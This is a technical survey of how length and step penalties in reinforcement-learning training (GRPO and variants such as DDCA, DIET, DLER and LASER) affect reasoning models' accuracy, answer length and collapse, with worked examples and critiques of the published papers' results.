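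A flat line shows that the step count ignores difficulty, but not that this does any harm. To test for harm, the designer can force extra steps on the tasks the policy failed and measure how many it then solves. For ReflexiCoder, that would mean forcing a second reflection on the roughly 720 BigCodeBench tasks it left unsolved. The designer should also force the extra steps on successful attempts, because a policy that can't distinguish them from failed ones would have to take the extra steps on both.

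Suppose 40% of answers are wrong, and an extra step repairs 15% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the correct ones. Across all tasks, accuracy rises by 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. If the reward deducts 0.05 per step, a policy that can't detect its wrong answers does best by stopping on every task. A policy that could detect them should continue on those tasks, where the extra step raises expected accuracy by 0.15. In this case, the step count is fixed because the policy can't detect its wrong answers, not because the reward is badly designed.

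Testing a policy by forcing extra steps can also underestimate what it could learn to do, as it did for Fan and colleagues' image model before reinforcement learning. If forced steps don't help, the designer can conclude that the current policy stops at a reasonable point, but further training might still make the extra steps useful.

If the forced steps do help, changing one condition at a time can identify the cause:

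| Change | Likely cause if the count then follows difficulty |
|---|---|
| Show the policy a score for its current answer | It could not see the quality of its work |
| Force different counts within each training group | Training had lost the variation it needed |
| Vary the limit in training and state it in the prompt | The policy had learned a schedule for one limit |
| Lower the step penalty | The penalty was too high for extra steps to pay |

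Only the first change can work without retraining, and even then a policy that has never seen such a score may not use it.

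## What goes wrong when easy and hard problems carry the same penalty?

A policy can still adapt to difficulty when every step carries the same penalty. In the three-task example, the penalty is 0.05 per step, yet the best policy takes no steps on the easiest task and four on the hardest, because steps gain more there. Papers on efficient reasoning often omit this point and describe a uniform penalty as ignoring difficulty.

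*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the stopping rule behind that example to language models, treating each token as a step. If the gain from another token shrinks quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones, a single penalty per token already produces short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. If a question is so hard that more tokens don't help, the model should stop early under the same rule.

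### How a uniform penalty loses track of difficulty

A uniform token cap ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens for an easy problem and 7,000 for a hard one, and training scores any answer over 4,000 tokens as wrong. The model can pad the easy answer to twice its length without penalty, but it can never earn a reward for solving the hard problem.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights under caps like this. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and on AIME, a much harder competition exam with 30 problems a year. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. A cap of 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME and from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500. The model lost a third of its correct answers on AIME but only 7% on MATH500.

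Giving each problem its own length limit doesn't always work. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined 3,000 problems on which the length of correct answers rose from about 2,342 tokens on easy problems to 7,365 on hard ones. With one limit for all of them, about 52% of the problems gave no useful training signal. Separate limits reduced that share to about 1%, but models trained with a global penalty still did better than models trained with any set of separate limits.

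A fixed penalty per token can also fail when the total penalty on a long solution approaches the reward for solving the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token and a wrong answer earns 0. On a hard problem, a quick attempt of 1,000 tokens succeeds 10% of the time and a careful one of 9,500 tokens succeeds 90% of the time. The quick attempt earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average and the careful one earns 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so training favors the quick attempt. That is the right result if saving 8,500 tokens is worth 0.85 of a correct answer, but not if the designer chose the penalty to trim padding from easy answers.

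Even a sensible length penalty can teach the policy worse choices if training weakens the link between length and success. Suppose long attempts at a hard problem succeed 10% of the time and short ones 2%, and the extra length is penalised by 0.04 whether or not the answer is right. Long attempts still have the higher average reward, by 0.04, so training should favour them. But if GRPO samples four attempts of each kind, all eight fail in about 61% of groups, and their rewards then differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a large one. Averaged over all groups, the advantage of a long attempt is about 1.0 lower than that of a short one, so training favours short attempts, despite their lower average reward. In bad cases, this distortion can contribute to a collapse of the model's reasoning.

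### The easy test lost more points

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) attribute the harm from length penalties to two faults. The first is that a fixed penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty, so it suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too lenient on easy ones. The second, which they call dilution, concerns the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward.

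Their repair is Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). It calculates one advantage for accuracy, using the whole group, and another for length, using only the correct answers. For a correct answer that is z standard deviations longer than the average correct one, the length score is s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If n of the N rollouts are correct, the answer's total advantage is

A = A_acc − β·(n/N)·(s − the mean s of the other correct answers)

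where A_acc is the accuracy advantage and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. Wrong answers have no length term. The factor n/N is the pass rate, so the penalty has full strength on a question that every rollout solves and a quarter of that on one that two in eight solve.

Standardising the lengths further reduces the penalty for each extra token on hard questions. If the standard deviation of correct answers' lengths is 200 tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one, an extra token adds about a tenth as much penalty on the hard question. The hard question's lower pass rate then reduces the penalty again.

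Peng and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets. AMC23 is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before | 81.2 (1,683) | 85.0 (4,662) | 71.8 (7,945) | 21.9 (12,158) |
| Correctness only | 85.1 (1,921) | 86.1 (4,166) | 76.1 (6,953) | 25.0 (11,202) |
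| Plain length penalty | 76.1 (421) | 84.3 (3,069) | 74.5 (5,336) | 23.3 (10,160) |
| DDCA | 85.0 (1,211) | 86.2 (3,248) | 76.3 (5,556) | 26.5 (9,616) |
| DeepScaleR, before | 86.9 (1,700) | 90.1 (3,093) | 81.7 (4,993) | 31.1 (8,301) |
| Correctness only | 87.2 (1,424) | 89.5 (2,843) | 82.3 (4,468) | 30.8 (7,994) |
| Plain length penalty | 77.2 (224) | 89.1 (2,036) | 79.4 (3,226) | 27.5 (6,437) |
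| DDCA | 86.9 (672) | 88.8 (2,082) | 83.2 (3,515) | 29.8 (6,109) |

The uniform penalty lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy by 9.7 points on the school problems of GSM8K and only 3.6 on AIME25, although such penalties are usually said to hurt hard problems most. Relative to the model's original accuracy, the two losses are nearly equal, at between 11% and 12%. The penalty also shortened answers more on the easier problems, by 87% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME25. It was too harsh on easy problems, whereas Peng and colleagues describe uniform penalties as too lenient on them.

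One possible reason is that the training set held only competition problems. The model may have learned to keep all its answers short, and it never lost reward when this led to wrong answers on school problems. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a penalty based on how an answer's length compares with the rest of its group. With their 1.5-billion-weight model, the penalty lowered scores by at least 5.8 points on MATH500 at every strength they list, but by at most 3.9 on AIME. With a 7-billion-weight model, though, scores fell more on AIME than on MATH500, so neither easy nor hard problems are consistently hurt more.

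DDCA brought DeepScaleR's accuracy on GSM8K back to 86.9% with 60% fewer tokens than before training. It also beat the plain penalty on AIME25 for both models. Peng and colleagues attribute this to DDCA allowing longer answers on hard problems, but its answers on AIME25 were shorter than those under the plain penalty. The better evidence for pass-rate scaling is that removing the factor n/N lowered the DeepSeek model's AIME25 accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9% and left its MATH500 accuracy almost unchanged. However, AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the drop is about one and a half problems.

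### Does a diluted baseline matter?

The dilution argument starts from a reward of 1 − γl for a correct answer of length l and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of G answers, n of them correct with an average length of L, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − n/G) − γ·(l − (n/G)·L)

Peng and colleagues object that the formula compares an answer's length, l, with (n/G)·L instead of L. Here L is the average length of the correct answers, and n/G is the fraction of answers that are correct. If two of eight answers are correct and those two average 8,000 tokens, the comparison length is only 2,000. The formula then treats a correct answer of 6,000 tokens as far too long, although it is shorter than the average correct answer.

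However, subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. The constant's contribution is proportional to the change in the total probability of all possible answers, which is zero because that total is always 1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this when it subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, which reduces noise without adding bias. GRPO's mean also includes the rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a group counts but not the order of its answers.

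Take correct answers of 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, six wrong answers, and γ = 0.00005:

| Answer | Ordinary advantage | With length compared among correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +0.55 | +0.85 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two correct answers differ by 0.20 either way, so dilution does not exaggerate the penalty for being the longer one. But the average difference between a correct answer and a wrong one rises from 0.60 to 1. Separating the two advantages therefore helps for a different reason from the one Peng and colleagues give. It changes the objective so that the length penalty can't reduce the reward for being correct, even when correct answers are long.

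Their experiment doesn't fit the dilution argument either. When they kept pass-rate scaling but calculated length advantages over the whole group, answers became longer, at 11,111 tokens on AIME25 instead of 9,616. They say this happened because dilution weakened the pressure on length, but earlier in the paper they argued that dilution makes that pressure too strong.

### Repairs that adjust the penalty

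Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) apply pass-rate scaling to a softened cap in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a model with 15 billion weights on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calls. The ordinary penalty is zero up to 14,000 tokens and grows to 1 at the limit of 16,000. The scaled version multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the pass rate, so a correct answer of 15,000 tokens earns 0.50 if all eight rollouts succeed and 0.94 if it is the only success. Wrong answers still receive the full penalty.

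A penalty that grows with the pass rate partly corrects itself. If shorter answers make the model fail more often, the pass rate drops and the penalty on correct answers weakens. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a released model that was also trained with this kind of penalty. The penalty applied only to answers over a set budget, and training alternated between phases with and without it.

LASER-D, from Liu and colleagues, keeps the bonus from their LASER method but varies the target length. It sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by the share of correct rollouts and gives each group its own target. Every 20 training steps or so, it resets each target to the shortest length that should leave at least one complete, correct answer among a question's rollouts. With eight rollouts, the calculation uses six correct answers for an easy question, three for a medium one and one for a hard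 one. The easy target therefore has to be long enough for only a sixth of responses, while the hard target has to be long enough for all of them.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let the price change over time. They choose a target length T and, after each update, raise the price λ if the average answer exceeds T and lower it otherwise:

λ ← λ + α·(average length/T − 1)

where α sets how fast the price moves. This resembles the way Tian and Yang updated their price for running time. If every token carried the price λ, easy questions could save tokens for hard ones. But Li and colleagues feared that this would reward answers for being far too short, so they charge only for tokens beyond T. An easy answer below the target then has no reason to shrink further, and the same T applies to every question.

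Ling and colleagues use a reward that needs no estimate of difficulty. A correct answer of length l earns 1 + α/√l, where α sets the size of the bonus, so each further token lowers the reward by less as the answer grows. With α = 4, going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward by 0.068, and going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.008. But the penalty per token shrinks in the same way for a padded answer to an easy question.

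Two more designs use the pass rate to switch the length penalty on and off. ASRR, the method of *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), turns the penalty off when a group's accuracy is below a threshold and strengthens it as accuracy rises. Wu, Xie and colleagues' own method, CODA, penalises length when more than 75% of rollouts succeed and pays a bonus for longer correct answers when fewer than 25% do. The team compared both methods with a uniform penalty on the same 8-billion-weight model.

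| Source | Repair | Uniform or fixed version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | DDCA, on DeepScaleR | 68.3%, 2,981 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens |
| Pardinas and colleagues | Pass-rate scaling | 71.0%, 6,000 tokens | 74.1%, 6,600 tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Targets by difficulty, 7 billion weights | 73.6%, 4,158 tokens | 75.4%, 3,315 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Adjusting price, 1.5 billion weights | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
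| Wu, Xie and colleagues | ASRR | 64.4%, 2,773 tokens | 64.1%, 2,575 tokens |
| Wu, Xie and colleagues | CODA | 64.4%, 2,773 tokens | 65.6%, 2,982 tokens |

Each figure is an average over that paper's main benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank the repairs against each other. Pardinas and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they changed only the penalty. LASER-D also updates its targets during training, so its gain over a single fixed target may not come from difficulty alone. Li and colleagues compared their adjusting penalty with one fixed penalty, which they don't seem to have tuned. They also tested LASER-DE, a variant of LASER-D that penalizes long wrong answers less. Its accuracy was 34.6%, slightly higher than LEASH's, but it used 25% more tokens.

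Taking difficulty into account doesn't always improve accuracy. In this table, ASRR does so but is slightly less accurate than the uniform penalty, with slightly shorter answers. The same was true for models with 4 and 14 billion weights. LEASH uses a single target for all problems, and when that target is tight, accuracy can fall more on the hard ones. With a target of 8,000 tokens, a 4-billion-weight model lost 8.1 points on AIME25 but only 2.7 on the easier AMC.

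Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the 30 AIME25 problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them, to see where their gain came from. On the six hardest, pass-rate scaling raised accuracy from 10% to 22% and lengthened correct answers by about 1,500 tokens. On the 19 easiest, accuracy fell from 96% to 94% and correct answers became about 350 tokens shorter. This is the intended pattern, but sorting by one model's results exaggerates it. The hardest group includes problems that model failed only by chance, and almost any other model would score higher on those.

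### Is pass rate the right measure?

A pass rate measures how often the current model succeeds, not how much reasoning a question needs. A model may fail a question because it gets a fact wrong, in which case more tokens won't help. It may also solve a long multiplication every time and still need all the steps. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore defines difficulty as the length of the shortest reasoning that lets the model reach the correct answer.

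Harder tasks tend to take more output tokens to solve. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard* (2026) looked at 346 tasks that AI agents had solved at least once and compared the successful run with the fewest output tokens for each task. The median was 24,829 tokens for the harder tasks and 12,388 for the easier ones.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, challenge the assumption that the hardest questions benefit most from extra length. They sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. On questions with a pass rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy was highest when an answer was about as long as the average correct one, and lower when it was shorter or longer. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. If that holds generally, a smaller length penalty on the hardest questions would improve accuracy very little.

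The finding is limited because He and colleagues only observed the lengths that the models happened to produce. A long answer may be a sign that the model was already failing to solve the problem, and forcing it to stop sooner might not have led to a correct answer. The data also cannot show what a model could learn to do with more tokens.

Their alternative, CARE, tests directly whether length helps. It splits each group into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards length if the longer half is more accurate and penalises it if the shorter half is. ALP, a method from *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), instead scales the penalty by pass rate. In their tests with a 4-billion-weight model, CARE scored 57.4% with 6,907 tokens, ALP scored 54.9% with 7,389, and GRPO with no length term scored 54.8% with 7,767, so pass-rate scaling achieved little here. CARE's signal is noisy. When the full set of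 16 rollouts favoured longer or shorter responses, a random eight of them gave the same result only about three quarters of the time.

Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found that answers are longest at intermediate difficulty, so models can write less on the hardest problems than on moderately hard ones. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. The paper suggests that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. Judging difficulty by the length of those failed attempts would make the easiest level appear harder than the hardest.

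Unsolvable problems raise a separate issue because their pass rate is zero, the same as for a very hard problem the model hasn't solved yet. DDCA applies no length pressure in either case, so a model could use its whole budget on a question with no answer. Pardinas and colleagues' penalty on wrong answers discourages this, but it equally discourages long attempts at very hard problems that can be solved.

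*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains models to identify problems that have no solution. Correctly declaring a problem unsolvable earns a reward of 1, and a false declaration loses 0.5. Suppose the model solves 10% of solvable problems and assigns probability p to this one being unsolvable. Trying to solve it earns 0.1·(1 − p) on average and declaring it unsolvable earns p − 0.5·(1 − p), so declaring earns more when p is above 37.5%. Without the penalty, that threshold falls to 9%, and the model would give up on almost anything hard. With a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 68%, and in the paper's experiments the share of unsolvable problems that the model detected fell from 75.8% to 69.4%.

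Lowering the penalty per step on hard tasks is a value judgement. Wu, Xie and colleagues describe giving hard questions more tokens as equivalent to lowering their penalty, but a uniform penalty already gives hard questions more tokens whenever more tokens help. A lower penalty gives them even more. In the three-task example, cutting the penalty from 0.05 to 0.02 on the hardest task adds two steps, which raise quality by 0.066 but carry a true penalty of 0.10. That is a loss unless quality on the hard task is worth more than quality elsewhere. Maximising Q − 0.02·n is the same as maximising 2.5·Q − 0.05·n, so lowering the penalty amounts to treating the hard task as two and a half times as important.

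A designer may well believe that accuracy matters more on hard problems, for instance because users can already solve the easy ones themselves. But scaling the length penalty by pass rate sets the weight automatically. If the model solves a question one time in eight, the penalty is an eighth of its full size, as if accuracy on that question were worth eight times as much. As the model improves, that weight falls, even though a correct answer is still worth just as much to the user.

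## How can a small length penalty make a model's reasoning collapse?

A length penalty's strength in training can differ from the number its designer picked. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When the answers in a group differ only in length, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one.

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to one question, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and each earns 1 − λ × length. The average length is 250 tokens and the standard deviation is about 111.8. The shortest answer therefore earns 150λ more than the average, while the standard deviation of the rewards is 111.8λ. Its advantage is

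150λ/(111.8λ) ≈ 1.34

λ cancels, so the four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive λ. With λ = 0.001, the shortest answer's reward is 0.3 higher than the longest's. With λ = 0.00001, the difference is only 0.003, but training pushes the policy towards the shortest answer just as strongly. For comparison, a correct answer has an advantage of +1 when half of a group's answers are correct and there is no length penalty.

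The cancellation stops when the penalty is very small. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and *APR* (2026) notes that the penalty weight λ drops out only while the spread of the rewards is much larger than that constant. If the constant is 0.0001, λ has to fall to about a millionth per token before the advantages in this example roughly halve.

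The weight also cancels when every answer is wrong, if wrong answers carry the penalty too. To avoid both cases, *EFRame* (2025) uses plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

### From mixed groups to uniform ones

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, worked out how the penalty's strength varies with the pass rate. Let C be the share of correct answers in a group, α the weight on the length penalty and σ the standard deviation of the penalty before weighting. If length and correctness are independent within the group, an answer whose penalty is one standard deviation above the average loses

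ασ/√(C(1 − C) + α²σ²)

from its advantage. The term C(1 − C) is the variance of the correctness reward. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all of them are. In a group of 16, the formula gives these losses:

| Correct answers | ασ = 0.05 | ασ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cutting the weight to a tenth reduces the pressure on length as expected in mixed groups but has no effect in uniform ones. With the smaller weight, the pressure on length becomes almost 50 times as strong when a group goes from 15 correct answers to all 16. As the policy improves, more groups become fully correct, so more of its training is about length even though the reward is the same.

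Training can discourage correct answers even in a group that mixes right and wrong ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a group with 15 right answers out of 16. Suppose each right answer earns 1 minus a length penalty, the penalties average 0.10, and the wrong answer earns 0. The group's mean reward is then about 0.84, so a right answer with a penalty of 0.16 or more has a negative advantage, and training discourages it along with the wrong one. The paper suggests choosing a penalty weight that gives a correct answer of average length an advantage of at least zero, but notes that this can still fail when every answer is correct.

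Chen and colleagues' remedy is to normalise correctness and length separately and only then combine them:

advantage = correctness advantage − α × length advantage

In the example with four correct answers, the correctness advantages are all zero. With α = 0.1 the shortest answer gets +0.13 instead of +1.34, and with α = 0.01 it gets +0.013. (The DDCA method also separates the two advantages.) But the length advantage still ignores how many tokens the model could save. Answers of 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens would get the same four advantages as in the example, even though their lengths differ by at most three tokens.

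Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 48.6% with 10,280 tokens before training and 50.2% with 6,097 after DIET. When trained with the Kimi k1.5 length reward instead, it scored 35.0% with 4,050 tokens. DIET differs from that reward in several ways, including a penalty that rises and falls in cycles. A better test changed only whether the accuracy reward and length penalty were normalised before or after they were combined. Normalising them separately, before combining them, gave higher accuracy at the same length throughout training. When Chen and colleagues trained the complete DIET method without separate normalisation, the results were so poor that they left them off the graph.

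There are simpler ways to restore the weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the division by the standard deviation, which is one of the two changes in their variant Dr. GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, where differences in correctness usually outweigh differences in length. A training method called DAPO discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. The table shows the advantage each approach gives to the 100-token answer, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.4:

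| Approach | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| No division by the standard deviation | +0.15 | +0.015 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | +0.38 | +0.038 |
| Uniform groups discarded | none | none |

Discarding uniform groups removes the pressure to be brief on the questions that the model always gets right, where padding is safest to cut.

### Collapse with a weight of 0.01

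Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with 11 different rewards. Each run used 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO, with 16 answers per question. In the central comparison, a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and only β, the weight on the length of wrong answers, varies. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens in brackets. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

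| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stable run | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.0 (2,977) | 84.4 (2,255) |
| 0, collapsed run | 87.8 (2,778) | 67.8 (970) | 59.6 (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8 (2,879) | 65.4 (1,005) | 65.8 (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0 (3,366) | 62.8 (832) | 61.8 (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8 (3,874) | 82.8 (1,812) | 66.2 (1,453) |

At step 400, all five runs looked successful. They had cut tokens by 16% to 50%, and accuracy was within two points of where it started. If the experiment had ended there, the results would not have shown the collapse.

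Lee and colleagues attribute this collapse to two effects. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty on wrong answers pushes length down a little at every step, and this adds up over hundreds of steps. In groups where every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty. They estimate that 2.8% of groups are all wrong on a question the model solves 20% of the time. They think the collapse with β = 0 has a similar cause, in which small differences in the brevity bonus have large effects once correct answers become nearly equal in length.

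They also claim that advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, which is wrong. In their proof for two answers, the difference in length and the standard deviation shrink together, so the advantage is always exactly 1. In a group of 16 it can never exceed √15, or about 3.9. Larger values are possible only when more samples are normalised together. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which proves that the weight cancels for agents that fail every attempt, measured advantages of 5 to 9 in a system that normalised over all the steps of a group's attempts together. The rest of their argument still offers a plausible explanation for collapse. The push towards shorter answers doesn't fade as the answers get short and similar, so the policy gets no signal to stop cutting.

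A bigger problem is that the printed reward doesn't match the explanation. It subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L) from a wrong answer of length ℓ, where L is the maximum length. A very short wrong answer loses almost all of β and one of the maximum length loses nothing, so longer wrong answers get a higher reward. The analysis instead assumes a reward of −βℓ, which penalizes longer wrong answers. If the code matches the printed formula, the penalty on wrong answers worked against the collapse, and the more likely cause is the bonus for short correct answers, which was 3 to 30 times as large as the penalty. Consistent with this, one run collapsed with no penalty on wrong answers, and the run with the largest penalty collapsed last. But if the code penalizes longer wrong answers, as the analysis assumes, the original explanation could still be right.

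Another of their rewards clearly penalises long wrong answers, because it subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every answer, right or wrong. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. But it penalises long correct answers equally, so its result can't show which of the two penalties caused the harm.

The table also has only five runs, of which one survived. If β made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that the survivor was one of the two runs with β = 0. Lee and colleagues report stronger evidence across all their rewards, with collapse in all eight cases that had a continuous length signal on wrong answers and in one of the six that didn't. However, the eight include the GRPO-LEAD reward, which by their own formula gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. Moving it to the other group changes the counts to seven of seven and two of seven. That still suggests that penalising the length of wrong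 answers is risky, but these rewards differ in other ways too.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The brevity weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before. On the easiest problems, it used 79% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it used 53% fewer, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

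It is hard to know why ACOER stayed stable. It lowers the brevity weight when accuracy drops, but this has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, because the weight cancels there. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, 44% of groups are fully correct. The published result also comes from a single run, and a fixed bonus for correct answers avoided collapse in one of two runs.

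Designers can at least watch for a collapse by tracking the share of groups with identical rewards. In the runs that collapsed, this share rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in the stable runs it stayed below 35%.

### A hard cap that worked

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that poor optimisation, not the design of the penalty, causes most of the lost accuracy. They used a very crude penalty, a cap of 4,000 tokens with zero reward for any answer that exceeds it, and changed other parts of the training.

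They first changed the method to divide by the batch's standard deviation. Under ordinary GRPO, the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model on AIME problems kept falling as its answers got shorter. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at the same length. They attribute this to noisy rewards, since a length cap turns many promising answers into failures. Their proof that noisier rewards bias GRPO more wrongly assumes that the average of one over the standard deviation rises with the noise. It falls, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

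They also loosened GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Tokens that hit the limit stop contributing to the update. Only about 1% of tokens hit it, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. With the looser limit, the model's outputs stayed more varied.

Liu, Dong and colleagues' last change was to discard groups in which all 16 answers earned the same reward, as DAPO does. At the start of training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they ran over the cap. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of questions. When the researchers kept these groups, the answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap, but when they discarded the groups, length fell quickly and then rose again towards the cap.

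With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average length over five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on every one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. In the LASER experiments, a 4,096-token cap on the same starting model had reduced its correct AIME answers by a third. A cap that seems too tight for hard problems can therefore work if training gives the model time to learn shorter solutions.

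Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried more elaborate penalties, including LASER's, which changed the balance between accuracy and length but didn't improve both at once. But the recipe made a stronger model with 8 billion weights less accurate on AIME, where its score fell from 66.4% to 63.5% after training with a cap of 6,000 tokens. They blame the public training data, and recovered the loss by merging part of the trained model's changes back into the original.

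DLER's results conflict less with those of Lee and colleagues than they seem to. A cap treats all lengths below it the same, so it gives GRPO no small differences to magnify, and Lee and colleagues also found that penalties with a simple threshold mostly stayed stable. Using DLER's changes to train a model on the rewards that caused collapse for Lee and colleagues would show how much of the problem comes from the optimiser.

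### Waiting until the model is right

In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to applying the penalty too early. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and applied the Kimi k1.5 length reward from the first step. Its answers soon became very short, and its accuracy became unstable. They argue that a model learns from whatever it samples, so if it stops writing long attempts early in training, it never finds the strategies that need them.

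Their "lazy" penalty applies only when the answer is correct, it is more than 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct answer in its group, and the batch's accuracy is within five percentage points of the best so far. In the earlier example of four correct answers of 100 to 400 tokens, the first three earn the same bonus and only the 400-token answer loses reward. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58 each. If the answers had 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, all four would earn the same reward and the group would have no effect. The margin therefore provides a stopping point that a continuous penalty lacks, although the normalisation still applies in full to any answer outside it.

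On the puzzles, ordinary training reached 79% accuracy with 2,632 tokens, while the lazy penalty reached 93% with 535. Applying the Kimi reward only after ordinary training had finished gave 82% with 763. The lazy penalty's 14-point gain over ordinary training is unusual. In three mathematics experiments, it shortened the final answers by 20% to 45% but changed average accuracy by only −0.1 to +1.7 points, so avoiding a loss of accuracy is a more dependable benefit than a gain.

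The margin and the delay both seem to matter. Accuracy dropped when Yuan and colleagues removed the 200-token margin, and also when they kept the penalty on regardless of accuracy. Restricting the penalty to correct answers was enough to prevent the worst of the collapse.

### Long wrong answers get off lightly

Some of the excess length that designers try to penalise may come from GRPO itself. In its usual form, GRPO averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, which divides each answer's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token carries −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages the longer answer a tenth as much per token. Among correct answers, training encourages the shorter ones more strongly.

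Liu, Chen and colleagues, who identified this bias, think it explains part of the growth in length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing every answer's loss by the same constant. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO the growth levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. They found the same division by length in all five open-source training programs they checked, including some that don't use GRPO.

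*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the length bias shortens answers when the model's accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. The paper considers the effect modest in GRPO, because positive and negative advantages roughly balance, and stronger in a related algorithm called GSPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found in a small test that removing both of GRPO's normalisations made little difference to accuracy. A model with a billion weights scored 52.6% on GSM8K after standard training, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the normalisations. But those runs lasted only 80 steps, and the length bias could take longer than that to affect accuracy.

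It is better to remove this bias before adding a length penalty. A penalty added to offset the bias would also shorten correct answers, which the bias already pushes to be short. Once the bias is gone, the designer can see how much excess length is left to penalise.

### Losing tools without an efficiency bonus

Tool use can also deteriorate when the reward depends only on the final answer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve math problems by running code over several turns. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

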